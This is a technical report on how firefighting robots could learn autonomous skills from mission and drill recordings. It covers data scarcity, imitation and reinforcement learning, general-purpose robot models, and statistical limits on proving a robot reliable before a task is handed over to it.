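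Fire also changes what things look like, so recognition software may fail on objects like those burnt at the German plant. Kramer and colleagues tested a similar gap by removing people lying down from the training data. Every system they tested then became almost useless at finding people in that position. Even with those people included, their best overall system scored only 18 out of 100 for people lying down, compared with 68 for people walking. The test clips came from the same recording sessions as the training clips, so scores in an unfamiliar building would probably be lower.

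Smoke can leave a robot's laser and colour cameras with little to record. In *AF-RLIO* (2025), researchers drove a small wheeled robot through dense artificial smoke outdoors. A method that relied on the laser lost track of the robot's position immediately, and its error averaged 12.8 metres over the run. Methods that used radar, alone or with other sensors, kept the error between 0.55 and 0.67 metres. Thermal cameras also help because smoke affects them less than colour cameras (*SmokeSeer*, 2025). But in *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures*, a review of wildfire technology, Baydemir (2026) warns that thermal systems can mistake hot surfaces for fire and that objects can blend into a background of the same temperature. A recording from inside a fire therefore needs both radar and thermal images, and most robot datasets contain neither.

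Ordinary images are also in short supply. *FireRescue* (2025) describes aerial image datasets of fire-rescue scenes as notably scarce, and general collections of drone images often lack labels for firefighters, flames or smoke.

### How many hours a small fleet would record

A fleet of four robots, the number that Hyundai Motor Group gave to South Korea's fire agency, might record roughly 20 hours of usable mission data a year. This assumes that each robot goes on five two-hour missions a year, for a total of 40 hours, and that smoke, faults or missing commands spoil half of the data. The number and length of missions are based on experience in the United States, where Kansas City's fire department had used its robot "a handful of times" in one year and crews brought a lumber-yard fire under control with its help in a couple of hours, according to Daily Dispatch's *Kansas City Fire Department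 deploys robot to help battle fire*.

Other robots already have far more data. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) presents an open dataset of over 3,500 hours from a robot station that costs $8,000. It lists DROID, a widely used dataset from a single robot arm, at 350 hours, while the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) lists it at 500, perhaps because they count different versions.

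| Collection | Hours | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Missions by four fire robots (estimate) | 40 a year | Driving and firefighting in emergencies |
| Drills by four crews (estimate) | 192 a year | Practice with the same robots |
| *RoboDojo* | 18 | 18 tasks for two-armed robots |
| *LocoManiLab*, remote operation | 9 real, 51.5 simulated | Humanoid tasks |
| DROID | 350 to 500 | Tasks for a single arm |
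| AgiBot-World | About 3,000 | About 200 tasks for two-armed robots |
| Open dataset for the $8,000 station | Over 3,500 | 195 tasks for two-armed robots |
| InternData-A1 | Over 3,600 | Simulated tasks for one and two arms |

At 40 hours a year, the fleet would need almost 90 years to match the 3,500-hour dataset. This comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, because the fire service wants a few functions rather than 195 tasks. In *RoboDojo*, 100 demonstrations of one task add up to only about an hour.

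Collecting 100 demonstrations from missions would still be hard. If one mission in four involved opening a valve, the fleet would record five openings a year and need 20 years to reach 100. The Korean robots might record no valve openings, since their listed equipment includes a water cannon and a hose reel but no arm. Their missions could supply data on driving and aiming water, so those functions are more realistic to start with.

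On the same assumptions, a larger fleet of 100 robots, which the Korean agency has considered, would record 1,000 hours a year. The number of hours of distinct data would probably be lower, because several robots would often attend the same fire and record much the same scene.

### Drills and other sources of data

Drills are the best source of training data for a small fleet. If each of four crews practised for four hours a month, as the Korean special rescue teams do, they would record 192 hours a year, nearly five times the estimate for missions. Crews could open the same valve from many positions, practise recovering from mistakes and measure the result each time. But drills are less realistic than missions, because a training building that crews burn every week has familiar rooms and no unexpected chemicals. Baydemir lists the limited realism of controlled burns among the weaknesses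 of existing tests.

Recordings of drills need to include the control commands if robots are to learn actions from them. For *Integrating Deep Learning and Augmented Reality to Enhance Situational Awareness* (2021), researchers collected over six hours of video at a firefighter training site in Santa Fe, New Mexico, and labelled people, doors, windows, ladders and fire by hand. The footage can train software to recognise a door, but it contains no commands from which a robot could learn to open one.

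Plant inspection could supply recordings of real pipework. Some refineries have 50,000 inspection routines, according to *SPIRIT* (2026), which also describes a test rig where a robot turns an industrial valve. If a robot carried out 1 percent of those routines once a year, at ten minutes each, it would record about 83 hours a year at one refinery. The recordings would also show what the valves looked like before a fire. However, they would mostly show a robot looking at undamaged equipment, and the plant's owner will not want it to turn valves during production just to collect data.

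Simulation can produce thousands of hours of training data, label every outcome automatically and let a robot fail without breaking anything. *LocoManiLab* also uses simulation to vary the starting conditions of existing demonstrations and keep the attempts that succeed. But a simulated valve is only as realistic as its model of rust, heat damage and friction, and engineers have few measurements of burnt valves from which to build that model. In *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) count the limits of simulation and the high cost of physical data among the main reasons why robot learning does not yet improve with more data as predictably as language models do.

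Data from other robots may teach general skills such as grasping. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes pooling many such datasets, including household and tabletop tasks. These datasets take little effort to use because they already exist, but they contain little smoke or rubble and few robots similar to a one-armed tracked robot. A fire service could start with them, add drills for the particular task, and save its rare mission recordings mainly to test whether the robot can handle real conditions. Engineers would have to keep those recordings out of the training data, because a policy could do well on scenes it had already seen and still fail on new ones.

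### Who may see and keep the recordings

The most useful images for training a rescue robot may show people who are injured or dead. If a fire service deletes all of these images to protect victims and their families, it loses many of the examples of people lying down, which Kramer and colleagues found the software needed. The service could instead blur faces in any mission footage it keeps and record volunteers lying in smoke and under debris. Volunteers can agree to be recorded, though they can't reproduce every injury or position.

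Plant owners have a different concern, because a laser map of a chemical plant can reveal how its process works and where an attacker could do most damage. An owner who fears a leak may refuse inspection rounds or demand that the fire service delete the data after a fire. Even checking the recordings can expose them. Narayanan and colleagues' system sent 20 requests to an AI model for each recording of about 50 seconds, so a fire service using an outside provider would send that provider pictures from inside the plant. The fire service could avoid this by running a model on its own computers.

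Accident investigators need the original recording unaltered, while engineers preparing training data cut clips, correct timestamps and add labels. The service should therefore seal one copy and work on another. Investigators or a court might still restrict access until an inquiry ends, which could delay training by months or years. Operators may worry that a recording of their mistakes, or a low score from an automatic system, will be used to blame them. If they can switch the recorder off, the service may have no record of the failures it most needs to study.

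The fire service and the robot's maker both have reasons to want control of the data. Hyundai Motor Group describes its robot as a data acquisition platform, and a maker that pools recordings from many fire services can train a better policy than any of them could alone. But a fire service that cannot get its own raw data cannot easily check the maker's claims or move to another supplier. In *FAR*, Schrön, Heisel and Pfleging expect that several fire services may bring machines from different makers to the same incident, so one fire could produce recordings in several formats with several owners. A purchase or donation agreement could settle much of this before the first mission by giving the service a complete copy of the data, including the commands, and stating what the maker may use for training.

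## Experiments in turning recordings into autonomous skills

Robots can learn a short indoor task from about 100 recordings and then do it almost as reliably as the person who made them. Long tasks are harder because one small mistake can put the robot in a situation the recordings don't cover. The best-tested remedy is to have a person correct the robot as it practices, which fire crews can arrange in drills but rarely at a fire. Broadly trained robot models are another option, since they already have many skills and may need only a few hundred recordings to adapt. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a robot learned a skill from recordings of real emergencies and then used it by itself.

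### From a recording to a policy

Imitation learning starts by splitting each demonstration into pairs of sensor data and operator commands. *Teleopit* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls a humanoid robot by moving their own body, hands and head. The system records 30 pairs a second, each containing a colour image, the measured positions of 43 joints and 50 numbers that describe the posture the operator commanded.

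Training adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until that output is close to the recorded commands. The simplest method minimises the average of (π(o) − a)² over all the pairs, where o is the sensor data, a is the operator's command and π(o) is the policy's output. This objective measures only how closely the policy matches the operator, so it doesn't take into account whether the valve opened.

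Averaging also causes trouble when there are two good ways to do a task. If operators steer left around a pipe in half the recordings and right in the other half, the command with the smallest average error drives the robot straight into the pipe. Many newer policies avoid this by learning the range of commands that operators gave and choosing one of them.

In use, the policy controls the robot in place of the operator. Wu and colleagues' policies predicted 40 or 50 steps of movement at a time. The robot carried out 20 of them, which took about two-thirds of a second, before the policy used a new image. Planning in blocks leaves fewer decisions to get wrong, but the policy cannot respond to a slipping gripper until the block ends.

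### What 96 demonstrations achieved

The task was to pick up a bottle from a table and put it in a nearby box. The operator succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts, and Wu and colleagues trained two policies on recordings of those 96. ACT, a fairly small policy with no earlier training on robots, succeeded autonomously in 18 of 20 trials. GR00T N1.7, a general-purpose robot model with 3 billion parameters, succeeded in 19 of 20. These are too few trials to rank the two policies or estimate either success rate precisely.

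Both policies came close to the operator's own success rate, which is impressive for so few recordings. But separate software, which the team had trained on about 220 hours of human movement, kept the humanoid balanced. The policies only had to learn from the 96 recordings where to put the robot's body and hands.

The trials took place on a tidy table, in conditions very different from those in a burnt plant. They used the same set-up as the recordings, although the GR00T policy also managed two types of bottle that were not in its training data. The policies had one colour camera and no measurement of force, so they would get almost no visual information in thick smoke and could not distinguish a stiff valve from a free one. A dropped bottle does no harm, and someone can put it back for the next trial, whereas the German operators had one attempt and were working beside a reactor that a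 dropped tool might have set off.

People can also make demonstrations without a robot. Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, filmed pairs of people doing tasks such as tilting a board together, trained a policy on their movements, and then trained it further on a smaller number of recordings from two remotely operated robots. Filming people was 5.4 times faster on average than operating the robots, but the total saving was much smaller because the robot recordings still took most of the time. Compared with making 50 robot recordings per task, the combined method took 8 to 25 percent less collection time and produced better policies on all four tasks. A fire service could film firefighters turning valves in a drill yard in the same way, but human hand movements are a poor guide for controlling a metal-rope loop on the end of a metre-long arm.

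### Why small errors grow

If an operator always drives a robot down the middle of a corridor, every recording shows the view from the middle. A policy trained on these recordings might make a slight error that sends the robot ten centimetres to the left. The policy then receives a view that was rare in training, so its next command is more likely to be wrong, and the robot drifts further. Engineers call this *compounding error*.

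In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell derived an upper limit on the harm from a policy's mistakes. Each of a task's T decisions carries a penalty between 0 if all is well and 1 if things have gone wrong. If the policy departs from the expert's choice at a rate ε in the situations the expert gets into, its expected total penalty is at most εT² more than the expert's. This is because the policy makes about εT mistakes, and each could spoil as many as T decisions. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple this extra penalty.

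At one decision a second, a ten-minute approach to a valve, about as long as the drive at the German plant, takes 600 decisions (T = 600). If the policy gets 0.1 percent of its decisions wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of completing the approach without an error is 0.999^600, or about 55 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the policy could make only about one mistake in 11,700 decisions.

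How long the robot spends off course depends on whether it recovers from its mistakes. If it never recovers from its first error, it spends about 149 of the 600 seconds off course on average. Ross and Bagnell's limit is higher, at 360 seconds, because it treats every mistake as if it came at the start. If the robot gets back on course five seconds after each error, the average drops to three seconds. A policy that recovers well may therefore be far more useful than one that makes slightly fewer mistakes.

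### Learning from corrections

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method for teaching recovery. Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations and let it run. An expert then gives the right command for each situation the policy got into, including the bad ones. The engineers add these situations and commands to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process.

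With this training, the extra cost grows roughly as uεT, where u is the most that a single mistake adds to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When u is small, the extra cost grows almost in proportion to the length of the task. In one test, the researchers trained a policy to steer in a kart-racing video game, and after 15 rounds of correction the kart stopped falling off the track. More laps of ordinary expert driving hardly helped, because they were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries from mistakes.

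The improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. A robot that drifts towards a pipe can steer back, so u is small. But if it drops its tool on an explosive reactor, it cannot recover, so u may be as large as the rest of the mission and DAgger offers much less protection.

Collecting corrections also addresses only one source of distribution shift, the policy's own mistakes. Corrections collected in a clean drill yard do little to prepare the policy for the soot, steam and bent metal at a fire.

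The same mathematics limits the usefulness of *shadow mode*, in which a person drives while the policy computes what it would do, and the robot records the policy's outputs without acting on them. This is a safe way to estimate ε during real missions. But the recordings cover only the situations that the person's driving leads to, so they cannot show how the policy would handle the results of its own errors.

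DAgger is awkward for people because their commands have no immediate effect on the robot. Michael Kelly and colleagues proposed a more natural version in *HG-DAgger* (2019). The policy drives, and a person takes over when something looks wrong. Engineers then train the policy on what the person did during these interventions.

The timing of an intervention affects what the policy learns. If a person waits until the gripper has nearly slipped off the valve, the recording contains several seconds of bad behaviour just before the correction. Huihan Liu and colleagues dealt with this in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2023) by giving more weight to the person's corrections and less to the robot's actions just before them. Poor corrections are harder to fix. In the Australian experiment on when people interrupt an exploring robot, some novices sent the robot somewhere worse, and a policy trained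 on their interventions would learn to do the same.

Under any plan that starts with remote operation, the most useful recordings, those of a person intervening, become available only after the fire service has started to hand over the task. While a person drives the whole way, the robot has no behaviour of its own to interrupt. Drills are the obvious solution, since a crew can let an unreliable policy drive at a training building and take over as often as necessary.

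### Learning from success and failure

*Reinforcement learning* lets a robot improve on its teachers. The robot tries a task, receives a score called a *reward*, and changes its policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. Unlike imitation learning, this method uses the outcome of the task, such as whether the valve opened, to train the robot.

The most striking results come from short, precise tasks. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gave robot arms a few dozen demonstrations of each task and then let them practise. A person watched and corrected the arm with a hand controller, and software judged from camera images whether each attempt had succeeded. An arm trained by imitation learning alone could push a memory module into a computer board 29 percent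 of the time. After an hour and a half of corrected practice, the arm succeeded every time. The success rate for fitting a flexible belt around two pulleys rose from 2 to 100 percent with six hours of practice. The person had to step in often at first and hardly at all by the end.

Physical Intelligence, the American company behind the π0.5 policy, applied a related method to longer jobs in *π\*0.6* (2025). It trained a general-purpose policy further on recordings of the robots' own attempts, some of which included human corrections. A second model estimated whether each action had brought the robot closer to finishing, and the policy learned to favour the actions that had. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and on some of the hardest tasks the robots finished more than twice as many jobs per hour and failed about half as often.

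These experiments are good evidence that a robot's own experience can make it much more reliable. They also show that this kind of learning needs a task the robot can attempt hundreds of times, a clear sign of success, and a person to put things back after each attempt. A person can return a memory module to its starting position in seconds, but a failed attempt at a chemical fire may cause the accident that the crew came to prevent.

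A fire service could still use the method on a real valve in a drill yard. If each attempt, including the reset, took three minutes, 300 attempts would take 15 hours. That is a lot of time for crews who practise four hours a month, although technicians could do much of the work.

### Simulated fires

Robots can fail in simulation without causing real damage, and an Australian project has used it to train firefighting vehicles. Griffith University and Cyborg Dynamics Engineering trained teams of up to five robots by reinforcement learning, in three stages. First, a single robot learned to drive to a given place. Then several robots learned to drive around obstacles together. Finally, the team learned to find fires, divide them among its members and put them out.

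The researchers then ran the policy on one real vehicle. It drove around physical obstacles while its teammates and the fires existed only in the simulation. The university reports a 99.67 percent success rate in reaching and extinguishing two fires. This would fit 299 successes in 300 runs, but the announcement does not give the number of runs or how many involved the real vehicle.

The result is better evidence for the driving and teamwork than for the firefighting. A simulated fire goes out when the program's rules are met, but smoke from real fires blocks the sensors, and burning fuel can reignite after the water stops. Still, the order of training suits staged autonomy because each skill builds on one that the engineers have already tested.

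The project did not use mission recordings, though some exist or could exist. Cyborg Dynamics says mine sites across Australia already use firefighting vehicles that have its control systems and are driven remotely by people. Recordings from those vehicles could show how much the simulated fires and obstacles differ from real ones.

### Learning safe ground from a person's driving

A robot can label its own driving recordings, which is an advantage over most other robot data. It can mark ground as passable if it crossed without trouble, and as impassable if its wheels turned but it hardly moved.

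Matías Mattamala, Jonas Frey and colleagues used this idea in *Wild Visual Navigation* (2024). An operator steered a four-legged robot through a forest or a field, while software scored the ground under its feet by comparing the speed the operator had asked for with the speed the robot reached. A small network then learned to predict those scores from camera images. After less than five minutes of driving, the network could identify passable terrain well enough for the robot to walk by itself, including through tall grass that a laser scanner would register as an obstacle.

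However, operators choose where to drive, so the recordings contain many examples of good ground and few of bad. A floor that nobody crossed may be unsafe, or it may just have been out of the way. The method is also limited to what is visible on camera, and a floor weakened by fire, like the one at the German plant, can look much like a sound one. The labels also don't transfer well between machines, since a floor that holds a robot dog may not hold Hyundai's 2.5-ton vehicle.

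This is still one of the most practical uses of mission data for a fire service, because every mission includes driving, nobody has to label the recordings by hand, and the robot can treat unfamiliar ground as unsafe until the operator decides otherwise.

### General-purpose models as a rival route

In the Korean plan, robots learn their skills from missions. A fire service could instead get most of those skills from a model that a large company has trained on many robots and tasks, and use its own recordings only to adapt that model.

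Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces this approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a large language model that could also process images and trained it to produce robot movements directly. The result is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements.

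Google DeepMind released a much more capable model of this type in November 2026, as Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks. The Chinese technology site 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), lists some of the success rates:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Serve pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
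| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked metal brackets from a bin and put them in the right compartments with 96 percent success. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that this took only a few weeks of additional training and that performance fell little when the robot moved to the real line. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that DeepMind has not disclosed how many attempts the robot made or how long the trial lasted. A 96 percent success rate may be acceptable where a worker can correct the roughly one attempt in 25 that fails. If opening a valve took ten steps, each with a 96 percent chance of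 success and no chance to retry, the robot would finish only about two times in three.

For a fire service, the small amount of data needed to adapt such a model may matter more than the scores. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes a version that adapts to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training. It also runs on the robot without a network connection, which would help inside a steel building that blocks radio. If recording one valve opening took five minutes, 200 would take about 17 hours, roughly the monthly total for four crews that each practise four hours a month.

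In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the company also acknowledged that transferring skills from one robot body to another remains "incredibly difficult" (Parada, 2026). A tracked vehicle with a water cannon is probably further from the training data than another two-armed robot.

### Language models at the controls

General-purpose language models can now control robots without special training in movement. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which such models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

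The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model always walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. No model ever got all the laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four of the tasks, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six.

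Language models have also done well on real hardware. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on a two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data. When the model controlled the movements from camera images, it succeeded in 90 percent of attempts at a harder object-selection test, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. When it could only choose from ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25 percent of attempts at a simpler test. Each attempt cost about $5, which is little for a fire service, but the team had to make adjustments because the model responded slowly.

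Poor images are a more serious problem. On RoboColiseum, a simulated test that 新智元 describes in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, image noise and a blocked lens lowered the scores of all four language models. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell almost four times as much as Claude Opus 5.5's, so a fire service could not assume that one model would tolerate poor images as well as another. All four did worse than a dedicated robot policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, but better at following instructions and judging space. In a smaller test, a model put blocks in a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

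These weaknesses may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months, after rising from 17 to 25 percent over the previous year. Language models now rank first and second on the company's index, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. Playground sells evaluations, so it benefits when the field appears active, but it also reports that robots are still slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

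The general models make the plan to learn from missions seem both less necessary and more feasible. A fire service no longer needs thousands of hours of its own recordings to teach a robot to grasp, but it still needs recordings of smoke, scorched valves and its own machines. The largest language models also usually run in distant data centres, so a robot that depended on one would lose its policy if it lost its radio link.

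One disadvantage of a general model is that a crew would find it harder to judge in advance whether a particular fire is unlike anything in the model's training data. When engineers train a policy on 96 recordings, they can look at all 96 and identify which situations are missing. Nobody outside the company that trained a general model can do the same for that model.

### Which functions robots could learn first

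Driving to a point the operator has marked is the best candidate for an autonomous skill. Every mission supplies examples, the robot can measure whether it arrived, and it can usually stop safely when it is unsure. The perfect walking record in Artificial Analysis' test and the Australian robots' success at exploring suggest that ordinary navigation is no longer the main obstacle, though smoke and fallen debris remain major ones. Japanese-style programmed driving may be enough on mapped roads, so the robot would need learning only for parts of the route that a fire has changed.

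Keeping a camera or water jet on a target should also be among the first skills to automate. A thermal camera can show continuously how far the water is landing from the hot spot, so the robot can correct a miss within seconds. However, there is less direct evidence for this skill than for driving, and steam could hide the target just as the water starts to hit it.

Reading gauges is different because the robot only has to look. After working with Boston Dynamics, the maker of Spot, Google gave its Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 model the ability to read complex gauges and sight glasses. Plant inspections could supply plenty of training pictures. A wrong reading could still mislead the incident commander, but the robot can send the picture with the number so a person can check it in a few seconds.

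Turning a valve will probably take longer. The closest published comparison may be screwing a light bulb in or out. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, an earlier Google DeepMind model, succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in. A handwheel is already on its stem, so turning it is more like unscrewing a bulb, and robots may soon be able to turn a clean valve in a known place. A seized valve is more difficult because the robot has to push harder without breaking the stem, and recordings of people doing that by remote control are very rare.

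Deciding whether to open a valve, and which one, should be the last skill to automate. Recordings may not show the reasons for the choice, the result may take an hour to appear, and nobody can repeat the same fire to test a different valve. A language model could help by reading plant diagrams and suggesting options, but the incident commander would still decide.

### Why learning during an emergency is riskier

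*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of robot learning, separates three steps that people often treat as one: training new parameters, validating them for release, and activating them on a robot. If the policy changes during a fire, all three happen at once, and the tests that justified the handover were run on a policy that the robot no longer uses.

What a robot learns during a fire is also less reliable. If smoke disrupts its position estimate, the robot may seem to have stopped when it is still moving. Software that learns from the difference between commanded and estimated speed would then mark good ground as bad. It would also mark ground where the robot is stuck as good if it mistook spinning wheels for progress. Back at base, engineers could compare the recording with data from other sensors and discard the false examples.

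New learning can also overwrite old skills. A policy that adapts to an hour of driving through thick smoke may get worse at driving in clear air, and the crew would not find out until the robot left the building.

The forest experiment is the best argument for letting robots learn in the field, because its robot learned within minutes and became more useful as a result. A fire can also change so much that keeping yesterday's policy is more dangerous than updating it. But the forest robot learned only to judge the ground, while the rest of its control software stayed the same, and its operators could stop it without consequences.

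A fire service could allow similarly limited learning during a mission. The robot might mark ground as unsafe and avoid it from then on, while only an operator could mark new ground as safe. If the robot wrongly marked ground as unsafe, it could be delayed or lose a route it needs to get out, but that mistake would not send it across a weak floor.

Robots can also adapt without any change to their parameters. Gao and colleagues point out that new observations can change a robot's next action, and that a robot can store records or skills in memory for later use. An updated map of a collapsed corridor is an ordinary and fairly safe example. Notes and code like those the language models wrote in Artificial Analysis' test need more care, because they can change what a robot does as much as retraining would. A fire service that checks only whether the parameters are the same would miss the change.

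## How much evidence a handover needs: reliability theory and safety design

A small fleet cannot collect enough real missions to prove that a robot rarely fails. Four robots would need more than six years without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 percent, and every retraining would cast doubt on much of that record. A fire service can still hand over some tasks sooner if it gets most of its test results from drills, puts simple programmed limits on the learned policy, and starts with jobs where the alternatives are worse than an occasional failure.

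### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of its missions, and one mission's result does not affect the next. The chance of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were 10 percent, the robot would complete 20 missions without a failure 12 percent of the time, so such a run is poor evidence that the true failure rate is lower.

Engineers usually ask how high p could be before a clean run would have less than a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper limit, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

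| Missions in a row without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed by four robots with one mission a month each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 months |
| 20 | 14% | 5 months |
| 59 | 5% | 15 months |
| 299 | 1% | 6.2 years |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 62 years |

A single failure raises the number of missions needed to establish the 1 percent limit from 299 to 473, or almost ten years of missions. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes a way of testing learned policies that certifies a policy only if this kind of upper limit on its failure rate, not just the observed rate, is no higher than the target.

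Makers of self-driving cars have a harder version of this problem. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation that it would take 275 million miles of test driving to show with 95 percent confidence that a car causes no more than about one death per 100 million miles. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. A fire service needs less evidence because it can accept a much higher failure rate per mission, but its robots also make far fewer trips.

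Small laboratory tests leave similar doubts. Wu and colleagues trained policies to put a bottle in a box, and one succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 68 to 99 percent. The operator succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts, which is compatible with 90 to 99 percent, so the policy may be as good as the operator or much worse. Gao and colleagues point out that even 20 successes in 20 trials would put the lower limit at only 83.2 percent.

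Comparing two policies takes even more trials. Gao and colleagues estimate that telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 trials of each policy. By the same method, telling 90 percent from 96 percent takes about 283 trials of each. Tests that stop as soon as the answer is clear can reduce the number of trials by up to 32 percent.

These calculations all assume independent trials. Twenty attempts at one valve on one afternoon share the same light and calibration, and probably the same operator, so they may provide only as much evidence as a few independent attempts. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), a record with no failures sometimes gave less confidence than a record with a few, presumably because an unbroken run of successes can be a sign that the tests were nearly identical.

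### Why retraining weakens the record

Staged autonomy depends on engineers using recorded missions to retrain the robot's policy. Once they install a new version, the earlier missions are evidence about a policy that no longer controls the robot. The new version is probably better on average, but it may have lost a skill that the old one had. If engineers retrained every month, each version would complete four missions before being replaced, and four missions without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 50 percent.

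In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how far, in the worst case, an old system's record supports trust in a replacement believed to be better. In one example, an assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its worst-case average failure probability is 11 percent, over a hundred times the 1-in-1,000 limit. This is the sum of the assessor's two doubts, 1 and 10 percent, because in the worst case the new system always fails if either doubt is justified.

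Ten clean tests bring the figure down to about 0.5 percent, since a system that always failed would have failed them. This is encouraging for a fire service, because a few tests of a new version can rule out the worst possibilities. But the result depends on very strong confidence in the old system, and four robots could hardly provide enough evidence for that. Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's record as the starting estimate for the new one, which can be too optimistic even when the new system is certain to be better.

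Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, argue that old evidence should count in part, rather than be discarded or reused in full. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions that the assessor is 90 percent sure are no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same, and the researchers leave software changes to future work, so old missions might count for even less after a robot is retrained.

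A fire service that rents a general-purpose model may not control when the model changes. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT released only months apart, and recommends that any reliability claim specify the version, the conditions of use and the changes that call for a new assessment. Refusing all updates is also unsafe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of an update against the risk of leaving a known flaw in place.

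### How easy missions flatter the robot

A sensible commander will first let the robot act by itself where little can go wrong. This is good practice, but it makes the robot look more reliable than it will be on harder missions. Suppose the robot fails at 1 percent of clean valves in clear air and 20 percent of scorched valves in smoke. If nine missions in ten are easy, it fails in 2.9 percent of all missions. If the commander then lets it act alone on as many hard missions as easy ones, the failure rate rises to 10.5 percent, even though the robot has not changed.

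The remedy is to keep a separate failure rate for each kind of situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for safety-related learned software. Each kind of situation then needs its own tests. A service that wanted to show a 1 percent limit on the failure rate for clean and scorched valves, each in clear air and in smoke, would need 299 attempts without a failure in each of the four combinations.

Operator interventions can also make the robot look more reliable than it is. If the operator takes over just before the gripper would have slipped, and the valve then opens, the log may show a success that was due to the operator. Counting every intervention as a failure would understate the robot's reliability, because some interventions are unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe the same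 difficulty with automatic braking, where a safe outcome after the brakes come on does not show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and the reconstruction may be wrong.

Salako and Muhammad also show that recording failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor is trying to be cautious. A robot's log should at least distinguish needless stops from missed dangers, and record the software version and conditions each time.

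### Ways to need fewer missions

Bayesian statistics lets a fire service take into account what it knew before the first mission, such as how engineers built and checked the software. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how much further use a clean record can support when combined with such knowledge. Suppose the service is 82 percent sure at the outset that the robot has no dangerous flaw. After 12 clean missions, it can be 95 percent sure that the next 12 will also be clean. Without that initial confidence, 12 clean missions could not rule out a failure rate of 20 percent.

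The method suits staged autonomy because it covers a limited period, during which more evidence arrives. It also shows why a fleet should grow slowly. With 92 percent initial confidence, 48 clean missions support 95 percent confidence in the next 240. Four robots, each carrying out one mission a month, would take five years to complete those 240 missions. If South Korea added the 18 robots it plans to deploy, the fleet of 22 would complete them in about 11 months.

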